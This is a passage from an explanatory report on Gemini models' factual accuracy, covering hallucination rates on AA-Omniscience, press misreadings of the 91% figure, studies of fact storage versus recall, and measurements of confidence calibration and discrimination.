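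### Fewer errors and an unchanged habit

Gemini 3 Pro gives fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro to the same difficult questions. Excluding partial and declined replies, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were wrong in the March 2026 figures, compared with 58% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is the more useful comparison for someone choosing between the two, because it shows how often each model would give them a wrong answer.

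The hallucination rate shows whether a user whose question the model misses is likely to get a wrong answer or some warning that the model doesn't have the right one. On this measure Gemini 3 Pro was no improvement. A commentary with the title *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* noted both results, the large rise in accuracy and the wrong answers to 88% of the missed questions. (It describes the rise as going from 39% to 53%, but 39% was the previous record for any model, not Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at the time.)

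When a model often declines to answer, users can trust the answers it does give more than its overall accuracy suggests. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got only 17% of all questions right in March 2026 with reasoning on, but it got 45% right among those where it gave a right or wrong answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two figures were 56% and 58%. Its answers were more reliable than Haiku's, but the fact that it had answered was almost no help in judging whether it was right.

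Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to Gemini 3 Pro. In the November figures, about 57% of each model's answers were right, again leaving out partial and declined replies. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 11 more right answers than Opus 4.5 and about 7 more wrong ones, which accounts for its lead of about three points on the Index. The Index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. If a wrong answer counted more than about one and a half times as much as a right one, Opus 4.5 would lead. Gemini's extra answers are probably worth having for quiz questions, but probably not for drug doses or legal deadlines, where a user may act on a false answer.

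### Press reports of the 91% figure

News of Gemini 3 Flash's hallucination rate spread quickly in December 2025, and the rate is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are false. TechRadar quoted a social media user who cited the figure and asked whether anyone could use the model for anything serious.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the questions correctly and missed 46%. Its hallucination rate of 91% is the share of those missed questions that it answered wrongly, which comes to about 42 of every 100 questions asked. About 44% of its full answers were therefore wrong, less than half the hallucination rate. The questions were unusually hard, so this share should be lower on easier ones.

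VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* also pointed out that the 91% rate did not mean the model was inaccurate. The headline's "dishonest" goes further than the evidence, though, because the rate doesn't show whether the model had reason to doubt its answers.

TechRadar avoided the main mistake but said the missed questions had no correct answer in the training data or no definitive public source. Every question on AA-Omniscience comes from a published source and has a definite answer. It is unknown whether a particular fact was in Gemini's training data, and a model can miss a question even when the answer was in its training data.

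The Decoder defined the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts. By that definition, every model's rate would be 100%, because an incorrect attempt is a false response. The article also gave GPT-5's rate of 81% as the rate for GPT-5.1, a newer model that guessed much less. GPT-5.1's rate was 51% in March 2026, and Artificial Analysis had already placed it below Claude Opus 4.5's 58% in November 2025. The error made OpenAI's latest model look nearly as prone to guessing as Google's, when the gap was wide.

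DeepLearning.AI, an education company that publishes an AI newsletter, defined the rate correctly in *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* and compared Gemini 3 Pro's 88% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48%.

### Limits of the benchmark

GPT-5 wrote every question, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its wording could favour OpenAI's models, though this would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro came first. The answer key may also contain mistakes. Jackson and colleagues mention manual review but don't estimate how many questions are faulty, whereas OpenAI did so for SimpleQA.

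Faulty questions matter more for a strong model because they make up a larger share of its misses. If 3% of the questions were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, and the grader marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on all of them, those 180 questions would make up 7% of the model's misses in March 2026. Removing them would lower its hallucination rate only from 90.9% to 90.3%, so this many faulty questions can't explain the high rate.

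Filtering questions for difficulty could have exaggerated the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. If Jackson and colleagues used the older model to check that questions were hard enough, they may have kept more questions that it happened to get wrong. Most of the 17-point gain on AA-Omniscience is probably real, though, because Gemini 3 Pro also improved by 13 points on FACTS Parametric, where Google selected hard questions by testing five open-weight models.

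Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies, including its own. It agreed with human graders better than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did, and it is given the reference answer, which leaves limited room for favouritism. Any bias towards Gemini would most likely lead it to mark some wrong answers as correct or partially correct, making the hallucination rate look too low. Possible bias is therefore a better reason to doubt Gemini's lead in accuracy than to doubt the 88% hallucination rate.

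Partial answers lower the hallucination rate because they count as misses but not as hallucinations, so a model that often gives them can have a lower rate even if it never declines a question. The effect is small for Gemini 3 Pro because partial answers and declined questions together made up only 4% of its replies in March 2026.

All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to questions about other legal systems or to users who write in other languages. Jackson and colleagues also warn against applying their reliability groupings to easier or harder questions.

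The penalty for wrong answers strongly affects which models look useful. At launch, a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 models. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the benchmark could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's March 2026 score from −14 to about 12, moving it from below the score for answering nothing to clearly above it.

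## Why newer Gemini models recall more facts

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 17.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to Google DeepMind, and its gain on AA-Omniscience was about as large. A newer model can score higher on closed-book questions because it stores more facts in its weights, because it is better at retrieving the facts it has stored, or because it guesses more often and is sometimes right by luck. Extra guessing can explain very little of Gemini's gain. Better storage and better retrieval are harder to tell apart because both produce right answers. A study from Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, suggests that better retrieval explains most of the gain, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

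### Lucky guesses

A model that declines many questions can raise its accuracy by answering them. If Claude Opus 4 had guessed at all the SimpleQA Verified questions it declined and been right only one time in ten, its accuracy would have risen by more than six points. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain little this way because it already attempted 98.9% of the questions. Answering the other 11 would have added about 0.6 points at its usual success rate, or 1.1 points if it got them all right.

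Fewer partial or declined replies could have contributed slightly more to the gain on AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 3 Pro gave 222 fewer of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every one had become a right answer, they would account for 3.7 points of the 16.9-point gain in accuracy.

Gemini 3 Pro's 17.6-point gain can't have come from making the same number of guesses with better luck. It would have had to guess correctly on nearly two-fifths of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed, which is impossible by pure chance when the answers are names and exact dates.

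In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. The best models answered 22–28% of the most obscure questions correctly, and Li attributes part of this to lucky or partly informed guesses. A model that knows roughly when a university opened, for example, is more likely to guess the exact year. Informed guesses depend on stored knowledge, so an increase in them would also be a sign that the model had learned more.

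### Storage and model size

A language model's size is its number of parameters (weights). Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience accuracy with size among open-weight models, whose sizes are public because their developers release the weights. Larger models were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher Omniscience Index than other models of its size and some larger ones. Size therefore seems to affect how many facts a model can produce much more than it affects what the model does when it can't produce one. The Gemini results fit this pattern, since accuracy rose a lot and the hallucination rate barely changed.

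Li measured the relationship on 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + a constant

Accuracy rises by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 5 points per doubling. This relationship accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among models of the same size, scores rose by only 0.13 points per month of newer release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but a fact such as a founding year can't be worked out from other facts and has to take up space in the model.

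When Gemini 3 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis used the same relationship to suggest that the model's lead in accuracy may mean it is much larger than its competitors. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so outsiders can't check this directly.

Gemini 3 Flash, released a month later, makes the inference less convincing. According to Artificial Analysis, Flash cost $0.50 per million input tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and $3 per million output tokens, a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's prices. It also produced 218 tokens a second, compared with 128 for Pro. Cheaper and faster models are usually smaller, but on the Artificial Analysis results page in early 2026, Flash's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was only about two points below Pro's. If Flash is much smaller, Pro's extra size added very little accuracy, and size is a poor explanation for Gemini's lead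 over other companies' models.

However, Flash could be cheap to run and still have a great many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Price and speed depend mainly on those active parameters, but Li found that total parameters predicted factual recall better, explaining 67% of the variation against 41% for active parameters. Prices also reflect business decisions. The Flash result therefore weakens the case that Gemini 3 Pro is unusually large but doesn't refute it.

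Li's line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. It puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 3 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.9 to 9.6 trillion. Li gives no estimate for the Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped decide which questions went into the second most obscure level, which inflates its score on those questions, and the Flash models share this advantage. Estimates for other large models are also uncertain, because only two of the open-weight models had more than about a trillion parameters. Li changed the scoring after *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique by Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers.

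The slope gives a rough idea of how much larger Gemini 3 Pro would have to be if size alone explained its 17.6-point gain. At 15.9 points for each tenfold increase, it would need about 13 times as many parameters as Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 29.7 points, the slope on the level of questions where size mattered most, it would need about four times as many. Nobody has published the slope for SimpleQA Verified, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Thirteenfold growth in one generation seems unlikely, though fourfold is conceivable.

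More recent training data explains little of the gain on AA-Omniscience, because very few of its questions are about new facts. But Google could have trained Gemini 3 on more text about obscure subjects, or repeated that text more often, without making the model larger.

### Following one fact through WikiProfile

Li's scores count right answers, so they can't show whether a model that missed a fact never stored it or failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to distinguish missing facts ("empty shelves") from stored facts that the model can't retrieve ("lost keys"). The researchers couldn't look for facts inside the weights of models such as GPT-5, so they inferred from the models' replies which facts were stored.

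WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions about it work as follows:

1. In the completion task, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just after "along with bassist", and has to continue it.
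2. In the contextual question, it receives the article's opening again and is asked for the bassist's name.
3. Two direct questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist's name without the article.
4. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.
5. Four multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise the answer among three false ones.

Each model answers every question eight times. Its grade on a question is the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers, excluding partial and declined replies. The researchers count a fact as encoded, or stored, if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the first two tasks. They turn off thinking (reasoning before the reply) for these tasks so that the model can't work out the answer. They count a fact as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and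 reverse questions, which they run both with and without thinking.

Suppose a model names Paterson in six of its eight completions. Its grade is 0.75, so the fact counts as encoded. If the model also answers the direct questions correctly but replies "Friends Again" to the reverse ones, it doesn't know the fact by the study's definition. The researchers classify the fact as recalled with thinking if thinking corrects the reverse answers, and as a recall failure if it doesn't. If a model fails both the encoding tasks and the later questions, they classify the fact as an encoding failure.

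### Where the Gemini gain came from

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models: the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, five OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family. The table shows five of the 13. The last column is calculated from the published figures, and the other columns are percentages of all the facts.

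| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Stored facts not recalled directly that thinking recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 53% |
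| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. With thinking, the models recalled more than half of these, leaving 11–12% of the facts encoded but not recalled.

The share of facts the model could recall, with or without thinking, rose from 79.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Encoding failures fell by 0.9 points and recall failures by 7.2 points, so better recall accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on this test. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts directly, and thinking recovered a larger share of the facts it didn't recall directly.

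Better encoding could hardly have contributed more, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already encoded 97.5% of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more room to improve. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, encoding failures fell by about 6 percentage points and recall failures by about 15, so better recall still accounted for most of the gain, but better encoding accounted for more than a quarter.

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience use more obscure facts, so storage probably matters more on those benchmarks. Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their results may not apply to other material. FACTS Parametric is closer to what they tested, since Wikipedia supports all of its answers.

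The two definitions also make retrieval look worse than it would on an ordinary test. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. Reverse questions caused 40–50% of the failures in the larger models. SimpleQA tests a fact in only one direction, so a model could get the question right even if WikiProfile classified the fact as unknown. The same definitions apply to old and new models, so they don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better.

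Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the replies, which could favour Google's models. But a grader based on GPT-5 gave the same grade on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 replies.

### Larger models may also retrieve better

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly helps it store more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study for a general audience, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains in factual accuracy may depend less on larger models or more data. Calderon said in an interview for *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) that neither helps if the model has already encoded the facts.

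The Gemma figures don't really support that stronger claim. The smallest model had few recall failures because it had stored few facts. A fairer measure is the share of stored facts that each model could recall, with or without thinking. Calculated from the published results, this share was 10% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 33% for 4 billion, 49% for 12 billion and 59% for 27 billion. In this family, larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of them.

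The improvement in retrieval that WikiProfile found could have come from making Gemini 3 Pro larger. The study helps to show how the model improved, but it can't show whether Google used more parameters, different training or both.

Training alone can improve retrieval. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason do not by default make the best use of thinking on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers improved this. Such training may plausibly explain part of Gemini's gain, but none of these studies shows that Google trained Gemini 3 this way for factual recall.

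### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

Thinking can help a model answer factual questions that need no reasoning, though it isn't obvious why. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a second set of simple factual questions. Thinking helped all three models, especially the weaker ones. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains were no larger for questions labelled as complex than for simple ones, which suggests that thinking wasn't mainly helping by breaking questions into steps.

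Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, even though the added text contained no information. A single "Let me think." helped less. Longer filler worked better up to about 2,000 tokens, then became less useful. When the model had many attempts at each question, filler never matched the benefit of real thinking.

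The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had recalled, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

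Thinking can also cause wrong answers, because the related facts may be false. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

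Li's results also suggest that thinking helps with retrieval more than storage. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it. The gains were largest on moderately obscure questions, and there were none on the most obscure. Some models did worse with thinking, probably because they declined to answer more often.

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't seem to have improved just by thinking for longer, since Artificial Analysis found that it used tokens more efficiently than Gemini 2.5 Pro across ten other tests. But Gemini 3 Flash used more than twice as many tokens on those tests as the September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so longer thinking may have contributed to its higher accuracy.

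### What "did not know" means

On WikiProfile, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the facts they failed to recall. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 12.5% of the facts even with thinking, and it had stored 87% of those. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 88%. Descriptions of the hallucination rate often say that the model "did not know" such facts.

Nobody has measured the share on AA-Omniscience, but it is probably lower because the questions are more specialised. Still, models may store even rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63% of the rare facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

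A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the model's weights. The model might answer correctly if the user worded the question the other way round, supplied some context or let it think first. The multiple-choice results support this. Models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but most were at least as good at picking the right answer from a list for reverse questions as for direct ones.

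## Whether the models can tell what they know

Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether the model had any usable sign of which answers were wrong. Finding out requires measuring its confidence, and researchers have published several such measurements for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but hardly any for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The answering threshold and discrimination

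In a simple account of declining, a model answers a question if its confidence in its best answer is above an answering threshold, and declines otherwise. The threshold determines how many questions the model declines. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, determines whether it declines the ones it should.

Instructions can greatly change how readily a model declines to answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had several models answer multiple-choice questions and then decide, in a separate step, whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 72% of a set of questions adapted from SimpleQA when the prompt urged caution, and 35% without that warning. With both prompts, all four models in this part of the study declined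 more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so their decisions reflected some information about correctness.

Suppose two models, Sorter and Shuffler, each answer 53 of 100 questions correctly, answer 41 wrongly and decline 6. These counts are close to Gemini 3 Pro's first results on AA-Omniscience. Both have an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 87% (41 of the 47 questions they didn't answer correctly).

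Sorter's confidence is a very good guide to whether its answers are right. Of its 49 high-confidence answers, 45 are right, compared with 6 of 15 at medium confidence and 2 of 30 at low confidence. Its threshold for answering is so low that it still gives all 94 answers. Shuffler's confidence also varies from answer to answer, but the share of right answers is the same at every level.

Now raise both thresholds so that each model declines 30 more questions, and then another 15. The table rounds Shuffler's results to whole answers.

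| Threshold | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers wrong | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Both | 53 | 41 | 6 | 44% | 87% | 12 |
| Higher | Sorter | 51 | 13 | 36 | 20% | 27% | 38 |
| Higher | Shuffler | 36 | 28 | 36 | 44% | 44% | 8 |
| Highest | Sorter | 45 | 4 | 51 | 8% | 7% | 41 |
| Highest | Shuffler | 28 | 21 | 51 | 43% | 29% | 7 |

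After the first increase, Sorter loses 2 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Shuffler loses 17 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and its Index falls. Users can trust Sorter's remaining answers much more than before, but Shuffler's are no more reliable than they were.

Shuffler's hallucination rate still falls from 87% to 29%, although its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Any model can lower its rate by declining more questions, even at random. A lower rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at recognising its errors. It shows this only if the share of the model's answers that are wrong also falls by more than greater knowledge would explain.

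### What a single benchmark run leaves out

Testers can plot the share of answers that are wrong against the number of questions answered. Sorter's curve falls from 44% at 94 questions to 8% at 49, while Shuffler's stays flat. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends a closely related curve, which shows how many right answers a model must give up to reach a given error rate.

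A more common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that the curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Shuffler's AUROC is 0.5 and Sorter's is about 0.91.

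The area depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If Sorter's three confidence levels were 99%, 98% and 97%, its area would still be 0.91, but it would be badly overconfident. Yona and colleagues give the opposite example, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help pick out the wrong answers.

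One run of AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA Verified tests a model only at the threshold it happens to apply, so it gives one point on the ROC curve. If the model answers nearly everything, that point is also in the least useful place, because it is near the corner where the threshold is so low that all answers pass, and every ROC curve ends there. Sorter and Shuffler both start near that corner, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was even closer to it in the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues.

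Yona and colleagues plot the SimpleQA Verified results for many models and find that none combines high accuracy with few errors. They interpret this as a sign that the models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The plot is consistent with that interpretation, but it has only one point per model. The same pattern would appear if the models could tell the difference well but knew too few of the answers, or if they answered too readily. A full curve for each model, showing how accuracy and errors change as it answers more or fewer questions, could distinguish these explanations.

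To draw one, testers need a confidence score for every answer, including those the model would normally withhold. Kumaran's two-step method provides these scores because the model has to answer before it can decline. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks only for the answer, not a confidence score.

### A smaller set of missed questions

Hallucination rates are also hard to compare between Gemini generations because each model's rate covers only the questions that model missed. In the March 2026 figures for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 3,660 questions and Gemini 3 Pro missed 2,646. The newer model probably learned to answer the easier questions that the older one had missed, so its rate covers a smaller and harder set.

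A model whose confidence reflects what it knows should decline more often as questions get harder. If the questions Gemini 3 Pro missed were harder and it still gave wrong answers to about the same share of them, it may have become more likely to answer rather than decline. But harder questions may also have more plausible wrong answers, which would make a high rate of wrong answers less surprising.

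The published totals have more than one possible explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3,198 wrong answers and 462 partial or declined replies. If all 1,014 of Gemini 3 Pro's additional right answers had replaced wrong ones, and it had treated every other question as the older model did, it would have given 2,184 wrong answers and the same 462 partial or declined replies, a hallucination rate of 83%. Its actual rate was 91%, which makes it look as if Gemini 3 Pro answered more readily than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

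Suppose instead that 792 of the additional right answers had replaced wrong ones and 222 had replaced partial or declined replies. This would leave 2,406 wrong answers and 240 partial or declined replies, matching the published figures, with no change in how the model treated the questions it still missed. So neither a level rate nor a small rise is enough to establish whether the model's behaviour on the same questions changed.

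Question-by-question results for both models would narrow this down. Researchers could count how often each model declined on the questions that neither model answered correctly. They could also check whether Gemini 3 Pro was right or wrong on questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had declined. With confidence scores, they could see whether the newer model assigned lower confidence to the errors it still made.

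Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, made this last comparison for several pairs of models, using questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 70%. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B had an AUROC of 0.77, up from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B. The gain came mainly from removing errors. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 had confidently got wrong, but it was almost as confident as Gemma 3 on the ones it missed.

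Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved in a different way. Its AUROC was 0.80, up from 0.71 for Opus 4.1. It corrected only 35% of the older model's 80 confident errors, but was about eight points less confident on the rest. This lower confidence is better evidence that a model has become more aware of its errors. Cacioli did not publish this comparison for two Gemini models, though the released data include Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

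### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The most direct comparison of the two Pro models comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The testers group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. They then combine the gaps into a root mean square calibration error, which gives larger gaps more weight.

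Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72%. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have had an error of 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing this. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has an entry with an accuracy of 37.5% and a calibration error of 57%, which appears from its accuracy to be Gemini 3 Pro.

The higher accuracy could account for all of this apparent improvement in calibration. If a model gave every answer the same confidence, and that confidence was higher than its accuracy, its calibration error would be the difference. Adding a model's published accuracy and calibration error therefore gives the constant confidence that would produce both figures.

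| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence that would fit both (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (older model) | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (apparent entry) | 37.5% | 57% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

Real models vary their confidence, so the last column gives only an upper limit on their average confidence. Still, the simplest explanation for the Gemini figures is that the models stayed about as confident, at a very high level, while getting more answers right. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its calibration error was 22 points lower, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain Gemini's overconfidence.

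HLE differs a good deal from a test of factual recall. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and its creators discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which probably left more questions with convincing wrong answers. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse found possible errors in around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, and the HLE team partly replicated this. An error in the answer key makes a model that is confident and right look overconfident. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro could have stated 98% confidence for most of its right answers and 90% for most of its wrong ones, and that difference would still be useful for choosing which questions to decline.

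### Other measurements of calibration

Smaller studies also found Gemini 2.5 poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions are about exact wording in well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The others cover spatial reasoning, mathematics, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

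The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model states and the result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed among the four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.227, both worse than guessing, even though they answered 69% and 61% of the questions correctly.

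Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about the same by stating 69% confidence in every answer, which gives a score of 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21. Its confidence may have been somewhat higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but poor calibration cancelled the benefit. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, matching the best model in the study. The study did not include Gemini 3 Pro.

Biographies are closer to factual recall. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared models' confidence in individual biographical claims with how often the claims were true. The average gap was 23 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9 for the older GPT-4o.

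### Measurements of discrimination

The AUROC results are more encouraging for Gemini, though they vary with the task. Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash on four benchmarks, including SimpleQA questions with four options and HLE questions without options. Kumaran asked the model to rate its confidence on a scale of ten verbal labels after it had answered and before telling it that it could decline.

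Two other studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) covers reasoning and agent tasks, and *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) covers questions about a table given to the model.

| Study | Questions | Model | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran | SimpleQA, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 |
| Kumaran | HLE, free response | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 |
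| Cacioli | MMLU | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 |
| Cacioli | MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 |
| Cacioli | MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 |
| Cacioli | MMLU | Gemini 2.0 Flash (older model) | 0.62 |
| *Confidence Comes from Experience* | Three sets of results | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62–0.79 |
| *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* | Supplied tables | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 |

All these areas are above 0.5, so stated confidence contained information about which answers were wrong, but they are all well below Sorter's 0.91. On MMLU, discrimination showed no sign of improving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison could miss a modest change, because Gemini 3 Flash answered 95% of the questions correctly, leaving only about 74 errors for judging its confidence. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a partial run of 981 questions.

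None of these studies tested Gemini 3 Pro. The SimpleQA result for Gemini 3 Flash is the closest to the closed-book benchmarks, but the model chose from four options. A model may recognise a name in a list that it couldn't recall, and a wrong option can look convincing once the model has seen it. Gemini 3 Flash's discrimination could therefore be better or worse when it has to produce the name itself.

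The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash on the SimpleQA questions, the probability the model assigned to its chosen option had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly better than its stated confidence. On HLE, it was worse, at 0.55. Cacioli also reports results on a separate set of 524 questions, where models could keep or withdraw each answer. Gemini 3 Flash's choices showed no detectable relation to whether the answer was right.

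Another measure of confidence is how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question several times. In one set of results in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agreement among ten samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for stated confidence. For the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement did worse, at 0.73 compared with 0.81 for stated confidence. Agreement can't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

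### What a higher threshold would cost

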